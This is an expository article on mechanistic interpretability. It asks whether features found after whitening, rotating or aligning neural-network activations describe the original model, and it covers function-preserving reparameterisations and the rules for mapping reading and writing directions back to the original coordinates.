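# Interpreting a neural network in transformed coordinates: does the explanation describe the original model?

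## Why interpretability methods transform activations, and the question this raises

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers in this field study very large sets of numbers, and they often change the coordinates of those numbers before looking for patterns. They rescale the numbers so that every direction varies equally, rotate them onto new axes, or fit a map that carries them into the coordinates of another layer or another model. The change may reveal a pattern that was hard to see, or it may create one that wasn't there before. Telling these cases apart requires some background on what the numbers are and how a network uses them.

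### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the vector of numbers a network holds at one layer for one input position. In a language model, each position is a token, which is a word or piece of a word. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, holds 2,304 numbers at each layer for each token.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has two parts: an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at a single position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of these blocks that most later work uses. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. If x₀ is the vector that stands for the token at the start, and aₖ and mₖ are what the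 attention and MLP blocks of layer k add, then the stream after layer ℓ is

x_ℓ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ).

A block reads from the stream by applying a normalisation step that rescales the vector, then taking dot products of the result with the rows of a weight matrix. It writes by adding a vector to the stream. Ignoring normalisation, suppose the stream has two coordinates and holds (3, 1). A block with the weight row (1, −1) reads 3 − 1 = 2. If it then adds (0, 5), the stream becomes (3, 6). Here (1, −1) is a reading direction, meaning a direction whose dot product with the activation is computed, and (0, 5) is a writing direction, meaning one that is added to the activation. They need separate names because they behave differently under a change of coordinates.

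Adding a vector v to the residual stream at one layer shifts the stream by exactly v at that point, but later layers respond through non-linear functions, so the architecture does not guarantee a proportionate or even predictable change in the output. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this point against researchers who cite the stream's linearity as a reason to trust their tools. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given direction matters to the network.

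### Features, and the tools for finding and testing them

The obvious unit to interpret is a single neuron, one coordinate of an MLP block's hidden layer, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts with no apparent connection. A neuron would be easy to interpret if, for example, it activated strongly on the word "blue", stayed near zero elsewhere, and pushed the output toward blue things when a researcher increased its activation. One proposed reason for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons.

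Researchers therefore look for directions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects it. The simplest such structure is a direction φ. For an activation x, the dot product φ·x measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of φ to x pushes behaviour toward the concept. If φ stands for refusal, φ·x should be high on requests the model is about to refuse, and adding φ to the activations for a harmless request should make the model refuse that too. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as a useful approximation with known exceptions. A direction that steers refusal need not be the only way the model represents it.

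A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a label from a layer's activations. Given a thousand prompts marked "refused" or "complied", a linear probe finds the reading direction that best separates the activations of the two groups. High accuracy shows that refusal can be decoded at that layer, but not whether the model uses what the probe found.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few learned directions out of many:

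f = σ(W_e x + b_e),  x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Here x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero, and f usually has many times more entries than x. The rows of the encoder W_e are reading directions, and the columns of the decoder W_d are writing directions. Training balances the squared error between x and x̂ against the number or size of the active entries. For an activation with 2,304 coordinates, the SAE might have 16,384 entries with about 80 active at once, and one of them might respond almost only to legal wording. Two measures of quality are common in this literature. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. A splice replaces x with x̂ in the running model and measures how much the model's loss changes.

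Probes and SAEs describe activations. To learn what the network does with them, researchers intervene. Ablation removes a component of an activation. For example, researchers subtract the part that lies along φ, run the remaining layers, and check whether the model still refuses. Patching replaces a component with its value from another input. For example, they run a model on "The capital of Italy is", store an activation, and insert it at the same place while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carries something the later layers use to determine the city.

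Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such evidence by the claims it can support. Probe accuracy and SAE reconstruction are evidence of association. Ablation and patching support claims about the effect of an intervention on the prompts tested. In their view, much of the trouble in the field comes from reporting associations as if they were effects of interventions, and transforming the activations adds another chance to make that mistake.

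### Three kinds of transform

**Whitening** is a linear map, fitted on data, after which activations have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations between coordinates. Let μ be the mean of the activations in some sample and Σ their covariance matrix. Factor Σ as E D Eᵀ, where the columns of E are the principal components and the diagonal of D holds the variance along each. The first column, PC1, is the direction along which activations vary most. PCA whitening is then

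z = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ (x − μ).

The formula centres the activation, rotates it onto the principal components, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In practice, people add a tiny constant to each variance to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. ZCA whitening also multiplies the result by E, which rotates it back toward the original axes.

For example, if two coordinates each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, the principal components are (1, 1)/√2, with variance 9, and (1, −1)/√2, with variance 1. An activation that differs from the mean by (3, 3) is three times as far from the mean as one that differs by (1, −1). PCA whitening maps these two displacements to about (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), and ZCA whitening maps them to (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both methods make the displacements equal in length.

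If one direction has nine times the variance of another, a method that minimises squared error has nine times as much to gain from it, whether or not it matters nine times as much to the network. Whitening removes this imbalance by giving every direction equal variance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, borrow the step from classical sparse coding, where it is standard. They also argue that training is more stable and less drawn to high-variance directions when variances are equal and correlations are removed. They acknowledge that some low-variance directions may be noise, which whitening scales up to the same variance as every other direction.

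Whitening also doesn't determine a unique set of axes. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) explain in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* that a matrix W whitens data with covariance Σ whenever WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Infinitely many matrices satisfy this condition, because any rotation of whitened data is still white. ZCA whitening keeps the whitened vector as close as possible to the original in squared distance, while PCA whitening packs as much of the original variation as possible into the first few coordinates. Both criteria are reasonable, but neither is based on anything the network computes.Lack of correlation is therefore not enough to identify one set of axes as the network's own.

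**Rotation** changes the axes but preserves all lengths and angles. Here it means multiplication by any orthogonal matrix, including reflections. People rotate activations because a feature may not lie along a single neuron's axis. For example, if the quantity of interest is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, neither coordinate shows it alone, but a 45-degree rotation puts it on a single axis. Whether the original axes are special depends on the part of the network. Inside an MLP block, a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes are special and are called a privileged basis. In an idealised residual stream, where every read and write is a linear map, no axis is special.

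Researchers can fit a rotation of a network's activations to a hypothesis about the algorithm it uses. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is true if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. A natural algorithm first works out whether the left pair is equal. To look for that intermediate variable in a network, researchers rotate an activation, replace some of the new coordinates with their values from another input, rotate back, and let the network finish. They then adjust the rotation until the swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts.

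**Alignment** is for cases where two layers or two models keep the same information in different coordinates. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) gives an example: coordinate 17 in one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can equal minus coordinate 203 in another, while both compute exactly the same function. Copying a steering vector (a writing direction added to change behaviour) from the first model to the second by coordinate number would then change the wrong coordinates. The same can happen between layers of one model. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) describes a transformer built so that each read and write passes through its own random rotation, and every layer therefore computes in a basis unrelated to the others. An alignment map is fitted to correct for such differences,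 typically by running both models on the same text, recording pairs of activations, and finding the matrix that best predicts one from the other.

The families overlap, since an alignment map may be a rotation, and the rotation in the matching task aligns a network with a proposed algorithm. In every family, somebody chose the transformation, usually by fitting it to data, before the search for features began.

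### What an explanation can be about

Let x be an activation of the original network and T(x) the result of transforming it. A researcher studies T(x) and reports a feature, a subspace or a circuit (a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour). The report may correctly describe any of three things.

An explanation found in transformed coordinates may describe the original network. Suppose a researcher whitens activations, identifies a direction connected with refusal, and finds the corresponding direction v in the unwhitened space. The researcher then removes the v component from the original activation x while the network runs, changing nothing else, and the model begins to comply with requests it used to refuse. The network's refusals on those prompts therefore depend on that component. Whitening helped the researcher find v, but anyone given v can repeat the test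 without whitening.

An explanation found in transformed coordinates may describe the network combined with the transform. Suppose a researcher fits a map from layer 5 to the coordinates of the last layer, applies it to the prompt "The capital of France is", and reads off "Paris". The model may have already computed "Paris" by layer 5, or layer 5 may represent only "France" and "capital". In the second case, the map, fitted on many pairs of early and late activations, adds the step to "Paris" that the network itself carries out later by other means. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related problem with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to stand in for a model's MLP blocks. A transcoder can match the model's behaviour while turning a computation of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts.

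The explanation may instead describe **only the statistics of the data the transform was fitted on**. Suppose a third of the fitting text consists of contracts, and PC1 separates contracts from everything else. Refitting on poetry removes that axis, though no weight in the network has changed. The network's weights influenced the axis by producing the activations, but the axis carries no information about what later layers do with it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a cleaner example. A function that returns the absolute value of each coordinate doesn't treat the point (1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0) specially, but a transcoder trained to imitate the function can still learn a feature devoted to that point because it recurs in the training data.

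Stronger statistical conditions do not solve this problem. Whitening removes correlation between coordinates but does not necessarily make them independent, and even fully independent coordinates can be misleading. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) reviews constructions in which non-linear unmixing yields components that are perfectly independent but still mix the true sources.

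What an explanation needs to describe depends on how it will be used. A monitor that flags likely refusals only has to predict them, and if the map runs alongside the model in deployment, a fact about the two together is enough. Someone who wants to edit the model, or to argue that it lacks some capacity, needs a fact about the original network.

The first step in finding out which kind of fact one has is to classify the transform. It may be a function-preserving reparameterisation, where matching changes to the weights keep the network's outputs the same, or an analysis-only transform, which is applied to recorded activations and leaves the network unchanged. The second step is to map the finding back into the original coordinates, using separate rules for reading and writing directions. The third is a downstream-use check, which is any test of whether the original model's later layers depend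 on what was found. This check has to follow the mapping because an ablation or a patch must act on the activations the network actually computes.

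## Deciding whether the transform preserves the model's function

### The basic identity

Suppose h is an activation and the next layer computes Wh. Pick any invertible matrix T, replace h with h′ = Th, and replace W with W′ = WT⁻¹. Then

W′h′ = WT⁻¹Th = Wh,

and the rest of the network computes exactly what it did before. In the earlier example, a block with the weight row (1, −1) read 2 from the stream (3, 1). If T divides the first coordinate by three, the activation becomes (1, 1), the row becomes (3, −1), and the block still reads 2. Whitening also subtracts a mean μ, but the next layer can make up for that by adding Wμ to its bias.

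Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, used this identity to change the coordinates of trained networks while keeping their function fixed. In a two-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, the logits (the raw scores for each possible answer) changed by at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and every prediction stayed the same. The cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The number of neighbours on both lists, divided by the number on at least one list, averaged 0.72, which corresponds to one or two replacements in ten. In a small image classifier, the neighbour overlap was the same, but cosine similarity changed less, by 0.05 on average. Two inputs can therefore be neighbours in one set of coordinates but not in another,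 even though the network computes the same function in both.

The identity also covers the last step of a language model. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves that whitening the final state leaves every token probability unchanged, provided the unembedding (the matrix that turns the final state into logits) changes to match. In both cases a linear map acts directly on the activation, but at most other points in a transformer another operation comes between the two.

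### What blocks the identity inside a transformer

One obstacle to preserving the model's function is the nonlinear function that gives MLP neurons their privileged basis. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). A 45-degree rotation carries (1, −1) to (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no later weight matrix can recover the original 1. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that the only maps later weights can undo after ReLU are permutations of the neurons combined with positive rescalings. For GELU and sigmoid, two other common activation functions, *Relative Representations* (2024) likewise gives only permutations combined with rescalings.

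Normalisation is a second obstacle. Many open models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, use RMSNorm, which divides the stream vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. If we ignore the gains for now, a rotation can come before or after the division without changing the result, because it preserves length. Whitening changes lengths. For example, the T that divides the first coordinate by three maps (3, 1), which has length 3.16, to (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Normalising (1, 1) and then undoing T gives a vector 2.24 times the correct length. For the activation (0, 1), the same steps give the correct length. Because the error varies from input to input, no fixed change to the weights can correct it.

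*DOTResize* (2025), a method for compressing models, partly avoids this problem by using the fact that any invertible matrix is the product of a rotation and a triangular matrix. It passes the rotation through the normalisation and applies the triangular matrix afterwards. By the same reasoning, a researcher can whiten the normalised vector that a block reads and absorb the whitening exactly into that block's weights, but can't whiten the residual stream itself this way.

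The skip connection adds each block's output to the existing stream, so both must be in the same coordinates. A change of coordinates at one layer must therefore be carried through the whole network, from the embedding to the output. If a researcher fits whitening separately at layers 5 and 6, the maps T₅ and T₆ will differ, and the skip path would need an extra matrix T₆T₅⁻¹ that the original model doesn't contain.

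Some rotations within an attention head also preserve the model's function. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), a head's value vectors can be rotated in any way, because attention only takes weighted sums of them and the output weights can undo the rotation. In models with rotary position encoding, which turns pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position, query and key vectors can only be rotated within those pairs without changing the result.

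### Which changes of coordinates remain

Sweeney worked out which orthogonal maps of the residual stream preserve the model's function when every weight keeps its original role. These maps depend on the normalisation layer. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling. Reordering the coordinates doesn't change their average, and flipping all their signs flips the sign of the average, but flipping only some of the signs produces an unrelated average. A LayerNorm model therefore allows permutations and one global sign flip.

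RMSNorm subtracts no average, so each coordinate can change sign independently. But if a rotation mixes two coordinates with different gains, no set of separate gains for the new coordinates gives the same result. An RMSNorm model with explicit gains therefore allows signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and can flip their signs. Two coordinates could mix only if their gains were equal in every normalisation layer. Sweeney inspected five public checkpoints and found no such pair, although up to 345 coordinates shared a gain with another within a single layer.

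The gains stop being an obstacle once a researcher folds them into the weight matrices that follow. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that any orthogonal matrix Q then gives an equivalent network. With activations as column vectors, the changes are:

- embedding vectors e become Qe
- reading weights W_in become W_in Qᵀ
- writing weights W_out and their biases b become QW_out and Qb
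- the unembedding U becomes UQᵀ.

The proof follows one token through the network. The stream starts as Qx instead of x. Normalisation gives Q times the original normalised vector, and the reading weights cancel Q, so the nonlinear function acts on the original numbers. The block then writes its output in rotated coordinates, so the updated stream is Q times the original updated stream. At the end, the unembedding removes Q. For a LayerNorm model, Ashkboos and colleagues first move the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which converts it to an RMSNorm model. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same identity to rotate models before storing them at low numerical precision.

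These results agree. Folding the gains lets the researcher use any rotation, but this mixes the original coordinates. Someone who wants to publish a list of coordinate numbers, or use that list on another copy of the model, can use only signed permutations.

Sweeney also measured what happens when a map falls outside the permitted set. Random permitted maps, applied to seven models, changed the logits by at most 1.28 × 10⁻⁴ (on Llama-2-7B-chat), which is rounding error. But independent sign flips on GPT-2 changed a logit by 105.8. In a version of TinyLlama with biases added for the test, leaving those biases untransformed changed a logit by 10.1. To check whether a transform preserves a model's function, one can build the transformed model and compare its logits with the original's. A difference of 1 or more means that some weight, bias or gain did not get its matching change.

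Signs are easy to overlook, and the cost of doing so can be large. Sweeney trained a LoRA adapter, a small update to a model's weights, to classify the sentiment of film reviews with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Then Sweeney relabelled the base model's coordinates with a random signed permutation and moved the adapter across in several ways:

| How the adapter was moved | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy, TinyLlama-1.1B |
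|---|---|---|
| Original model, before relabelling | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Correct permutation and signs | 0.944 | 0.950 |
| Correct permutation, all signs positive | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| No adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |

On Qwen, applying the permutation without the signs erased everything the adapter had learned, and copying the adapter unchanged did better. On TinyLlama, the permutation without the signs did slightly better than copying the adapter unchanged, but it still lost about three quarters of the adapter's gain.

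### Testing a finding by relabelling coordinates

The permitted maps can be used to audit any finding that identifies specific coordinates. The researcher relabels the model with an exact symmetry, confirms that its outputs haven't changed, and compares the coordinates the method identifies before and after. When Sweeney did this for a gradient-based attribution method on four language models, none of the top ten coordinates kept its number, but all ten matched after being mapped back to the original numbering. The top ten coordinates of a refusal direction in Llama-2 also matched after mapping back. The audit catches mistakes in how a method handles coordinates, but it can't establish that the identified coordinates matter to the model's function, because a method that consistently picked irrelevant coordinates would also pass.

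In such tests the researcher knows the correct answer, having done the relabelling. That answer isn't known in advance for models from real training runs, and Sweeney's results on them depend on whether one model descends from the other. When one was a fine-tuned descendant of the other, between 96.2% and 100% of coordinates kept their index and sign across several Qwen2.5 and TinyLlama pairs. Fitting a map between such models can increase the error. An SAE from the base Qwen2.5-1.5B model had a normalised squared error of 0.673 on the activations of its mathematics-tuned descendant when Sweeney left the coordinates alone, and 1.115 after a fitted rotation.

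Between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were pretrained separately, the best signed permutation predicted held-out activations worse than their mean would have (R² = −0.722). A fitted rotation reached 0.146, and an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on its size reached 0.467. In the smaller 0.5B pair, 28 of 896 coordinates kept the same partner and sign across different kinds of text, and ten of those had a negative sign. Sweeney tested those ten by pushing a coordinate in one model and its partner in the other by two standard deviations and correlating the resulting changes in the logits. The mean correlation was 0.13 with the fitted sign and −0.11 with the sign removed. The signs therefore have some causal meaning, though even correctly matched coordinates have only weakly similar effects. A large number of negative signs in a fitted map is not by itself evidence of a real correspondence,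 because Sweeney got about half negative after shuffling the data to remove any true correspondence.

### Three classes of transform

Rotating the residual stream of an RMSNorm model with folded gains is a reparameterisation that preserves the model's function on every input, even if the rotation came from principal components fitted on contracts. The data only determined which axes the researcher looks at.

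Whitening recorded residual-stream activations before training an SAE on them is an analysis-only transform. It is invertible, so the researcher can return exactly to the original coordinates. But the network never computes with the whitened vectors, so its unchanged behaviour is not evidence about any feature the SAE finds in them.

Lossy or learned transforms discard information or add a fitted computation. Keeping only the top hundred principal components is lossy. SAEs and transcoders are both lossy and learned. A fitted alignment map between two layers also belongs in this class, even if its matrix is invertible, because it predicts one layer's activations from the other's instead of redescribing the same activations.

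Whether a transform preserves the function depends on how the researcher uses the matrix, so one procedure can preserve the function at one step and change it at the next. Ashkboos and colleagues first rotate a model onto its principal components, which preserves the function, and then delete the minor components to make the model smaller, which changes it. Removing up to 25% of the parameters kept 99% of Llama-2 70B's performance on tasks prompted without examples, but 90% of Phi-2's. Measurements like these are needed to show how much of the function survives the deletion, but not the rotation, because the algebra guarantees that the rotation preserves the function.

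Whitening can also lose information unintentionally. For instance, LayerNorm's mean subtraction makes the coordinates sum to zero, so the variance along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) is zero and whitening would have to divide by zero. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the same direction as the reason LayerNorm blocks general rotations. Dropping this direction is harmless at that point in the network, but dropping every direction with small variance may not be, because later weights can be large along those directions.

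### What an invertible map leaves unchanged

The following table compares a finding before and after a change of coordinates. "Same" means the finding, once converted, carries over exactly.

| Quantity | Any invertible linear map | Rotation | Signed permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a linear probe with no penalty on its weights | same | same | same |
| Rank of a set of activations | same | same | same |
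| Product of a reading direction and an activation or writing direction | same | same | same |
| Length, cosine similarity, nearest neighbours | changes | same | same |
| Principal components | changes | same | same |
| Best linear probe with a penalty on squared weights | changes | same | same |
| SAE optimum | changes | same | same |
| The k neurons with the largest values | changes | changes | same, after renaming |

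(For the last row, the k largest are the largest in absolute value.)

The reading–writing product stays the same because its two factors change in opposite ways. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) gives the example of rescaling, where multiplying a coordinate by d divides the gradient of the output with respect to that coordinate by d. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that gradients with respect to the network's input also stay the same, because the input's coordinates don't change.

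*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that a claim about representations is incomplete until it specifies which changes of description leave it true. On this account, "models represent concepts as directions" covers several separate claims. "A linear probe can recover refusal" is true in every row-preserving sense in the table's left column, but "refusal and harmfulness are nearly orthogonal" requires a choice of lengths and angles.

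The lower rows change even though an invertible map loses no information, because the methods behind them minimise quantities that depend on coordinates. In transformed coordinates, the squared error of a reconstruction x̂ is

‖T(x − x̂)‖² = (x − x̂)ᵀTᵀT(x − x̂).

For a rotation, TᵀT is the identity matrix, so the error is unchanged. For whitening, TᵀT is the inverse of the covariance matrix, so an error along a low-variance direction is weighted more heavily than an equal error along a high-variance one.

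Suppose an activation lies 3 units from the mean along a direction with standard deviation 3, and 1.5 units along a direction with standard deviation 1. An SAE has one feature for each direction but can use only one of them on this token. In the original coordinates, using the high-variance feature leaves a squared error of 1.5² = 2.25, and using the low-variance feature leaves 3² = 9. After whitening, the displacements are 1 and 1.5. Using the high-variance feature still leaves an error of 2.25, but using the low-variance feature now leaves only 1. Whitening has changed which feature gives the smaller error, although the token and the network are the same.

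Sparsity alone isn't enough to cause this. If a set of decoder directions rebuilt every activation exactly, then multiplying each direction by T would rebuild every transformed activation with the same active entries. Actual SAEs leave some error, and the transform changes how much each error adds to the loss. SAEs that penalise the size of the entries, and not only their number, depend on the coordinates in a second way. They usually hold every decoder column at length 1, so a transform that changes those lengths also changes how heavily the penalty falls on each feature.

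### Steering and the problem of many equivalent directions

Staying in the original coordinates does not guarantee a unique answer either. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) consider adding a small steering vector v to an activation. To a first approximation, the logits change by Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v to that approximation, and a researcher can't tell from behaviour alone which of them the network uses.

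Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B tested this with steering vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment. Adding random unit vectors perpendicular to the steering vector v hardly changed how classifiers scored the output. The average standardised difference was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. The experiments also compared vectors extracted by the difference between means with those extracted by the first principal component. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but their effects differed by only 0.19.

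The first-order argument is correct wherever such a v₀ exists. The experiments are weaker evidence, because a random unit vector may be short compared with v, and two vectors that both have very little effect will also appear equivalent. The argument still matters for anyone who transforms activations, because a method that selects the shortest of all the vectors with the same effect will usually select a different one after whitening. Successful steering with either vector doesn't show that the network itself uses that vector.

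### Are the network's own coordinates special?

When many descriptions give the same function, one response is to treat the coordinates as arbitrary and accept only claims that hold in all of them. Cain recommends either this or explicitly choosing standard coordinates, such as whitened ones. Joshi and colleagues discuss a related proposal by Barbiero and colleagues, which holds that if an explanation changes between two internal descriptions that give the same behaviour, the change reflects the interpreter's choice and nothing in the model. Joshi and colleagues object that the proposal does not specify how explanations that change in this way lead to concrete failures of existing methods.

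One comparison of separately trained models gives good evidence that coordinate 17 in one model doesn't correspond to coordinate 17 in another, but it leaves open whether each model has special coordinates under different numbers. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random starting points. The rotation R that best aligned one copy's activations with another's was as far from the identity as a random rotation would be, to within 0.1%, and its eigenvalues were distributed like those of a random rotation. McCann concludes that training picks the coordinates essentially at random. But a random reshuffling of the coordinates would give similar results. The squared distance from the identity is 2d − 2 tr(R), where d is the number of coordinates and tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries of R, and a random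 reshuffling also has a trace close to zero. It would come close to passing the eigenvalue test as well.

The opposing view is that training makes some coordinates special, so the native basis is a source of evidence. Elhage and colleagues started from the observation that in large transformers, a few residual-stream coordinates take values up to twenty times larger than any other. If the coordinates were arbitrary, a large feature should spread over many of them. They measured this spread by computing the kurtosis of each activation's coordinates, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. The kurtosis was far above 3 in a 200-million-parameter model and fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the activations.

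Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred axes did not remove them. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, so the outliers were not necessary for the computation. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers learned as well as the ordinary model, but their outliers appeared in the layers' coordinates instead of the stream's. When every read and write had a separate rotation, the outliers nearly vanished. The team tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales each weight's update by that weight's own gradient history.

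Later work makes this explanation more likely. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes rotating a network's parameters, training it, and then undoing the rotation. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows why. Adam squares each gradient entry, and squaring does not commute with rotation, though it does commute with reordering coordinates and flipping their signs. Singh started with pairs of transformers that computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. Gradient descent kept each pair equivalent, but Adam made them diverge at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. The changes of coordinates that don't affect Adam are therefore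 signed permutations, the same ones that Sweeney found for RMSNorm with explicit gains. This also matters for SAEs, because most are trained with Adam. A rotation also rotates the SAE's optimum, but training may reach a different solution.

Whether a transform preserves the model's function is a separate question from how much information the native coordinates carry. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured that information in the residual streams of twelve language models. They matched each unit of one model to the single most correlated coordinate of another and scored the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with native coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that appeared in every comparison. In most models, native coordinates also matched linguistic properties such as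 grammaticality slightly better than randomly rotated ones did. An optimised rotation did far better than either. In Pythia models, the advantage of native coordinates was close to zero before training and grew throughout training, which fits the idea that training creates it.

The case is stronger for MLP neurons, where the nonlinearity acts along the axes. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that this can force axes to agree across networks. Suppose two networks solve the same task and an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) relates their activations in each of two adjacent layers. Then every neuron whose nonlinearity the task uses must match one neuron in the other network, up to a rescaling. Networks with no spare neurons that solve a hard task use most or all of their neurons, so their axes must line up. The theorem requires an exact affine relation, which real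 networks only approximate, although the paper also proves approximate versions. The theorem does not apply to the residual stream, which has no nonlinearity between its reads and writes.

The two views of the residual stream are less opposed than they look. The rotated models of Elhage and colleagues show that the function doesn't depend on the native axes, while the measurements of de Varda and colleagues show that training still slightly favors features along a native axis over those along a random direction. That gap, 0.02 in correlation, is too small to count against a feature that whitening or a rotation has revealed along another direction.

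## Mapping a finding back to the original coordinates

A researcher must convert a whitened feature to the original coordinates before steering with it or ablating it. The right conversion depends on how the feature will be used. A writing direction and a reading direction that have the same coordinates in whitened space usually convert to different directions in the original space.

### The conversion rules

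Let z = W(x − μ), where x is an activation, μ is the mean activation, and W is now an invertible whitening matrix, not one of the network's weight matrices.

For a writing direction, adding d′ to z should have the same result as adding some vector d to x. Adding d to x gives

W(x + d − μ) = z + Wd,

so Wd must equal d′, and therefore d = W⁻¹d′. The mean drops out because a displacement is a difference between two activations.

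A reading direction r′ produces the number r′·z, and the converted direction must produce the same number from x:

r′·z = r′ᵀW(x − μ) = (Wᵀr′)·x − (Wᵀr′)·μ.

The reading direction is therefore r = Wᵀr′, and the readout gains a constant, −r·μ. Combining the rules for reading and writing directions gives r·d = r′ᵀWW⁻¹d′ = r′·d′, so any invertible map preserves their dot product.

| In whitened space | In the original coordinates |
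|---|---|
| Point z (a cluster centre or a reconstruction) | W⁻¹z + μ |
| Writing direction d′ | W⁻¹d′ |
| Reading direction r′ with bias b′ | Wᵀr′ with bias b′ − r′ᵀWμ |

With PCA whitening, W⁻¹ multiplies each coordinate of a writing direction by the standard deviation along the corresponding principal component, and Wᵀ divides each coordinate of a reading direction by that standard deviation. With a rotation, W⁻¹ and Wᵀ are the same matrix, so someone who has only worked with rotations may never notice that reading and writing directions have different mapping rules.

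An SAE trained on whitened activations needs one conversion for its decoder columns and another for its encoder rows. Sarawatula and Klindt wrap the trained SAE in code that whitens its input and unwhitens its output. This is enough for measuring reconstruction, but steering with a single decoder column requires converting that column. Converted columns also have different lengths, so two features that both have an activation of 3 can change the model's original activations by very different amounts.

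### A two-dimensional example

Suppose x₁ has standard deviation 10, x₂ has standard deviation 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then W = diag(0.1, 1). A researcher whitens the activations and finds the direction (1, 1).

The direction (1, 1) in standardized coordinates maps back to (10, 1) as a writing direction, because one standard deviation is 10 units of x₁ but only 1 unit of x₂. It maps back to (0.1, 1) as a reading direction, because x₁ varies 10 times as much as x₂ and so needs a tenth of the weight to count equally. These two vectors are about 79 degrees apart (cosine 0.198).

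An activation that differs from the mean by (20, 3) illustrates the reading rule. Its whitened form is (2, 3), whose dot product with (1, 1) is 5. In the original coordinates, the dot product of the displacement with the reading version, (0.1, 1), is also 2 + 3 = 5. Using the writing version, (10, 1), would give 203, nearly all of it from x₁. Using the reading version to write also fails, because adding (0.1, 1) to an activation moves its whitened form by (0.01, 1) instead of (1, 1), so x₁ hardly changes.

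Mapping back also changes the angles between features. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal in whitened space. They map back to (10, 1) and (10, −1) as writing directions, with a cosine of 0.980, and to (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) as reading directions, with a cosine of −0.980.

### Decoding weights and the patterns behind them

Neuroimaging researchers had the same problem with brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two measurement channels. One records a signal of interest plus a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the distractor. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best decoder has weights (1, −1). The weights are equal in magnitude even though none of the signal reaches the second channel,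 so a surgeon who used them to decide where to cut could cut in the wrong place.

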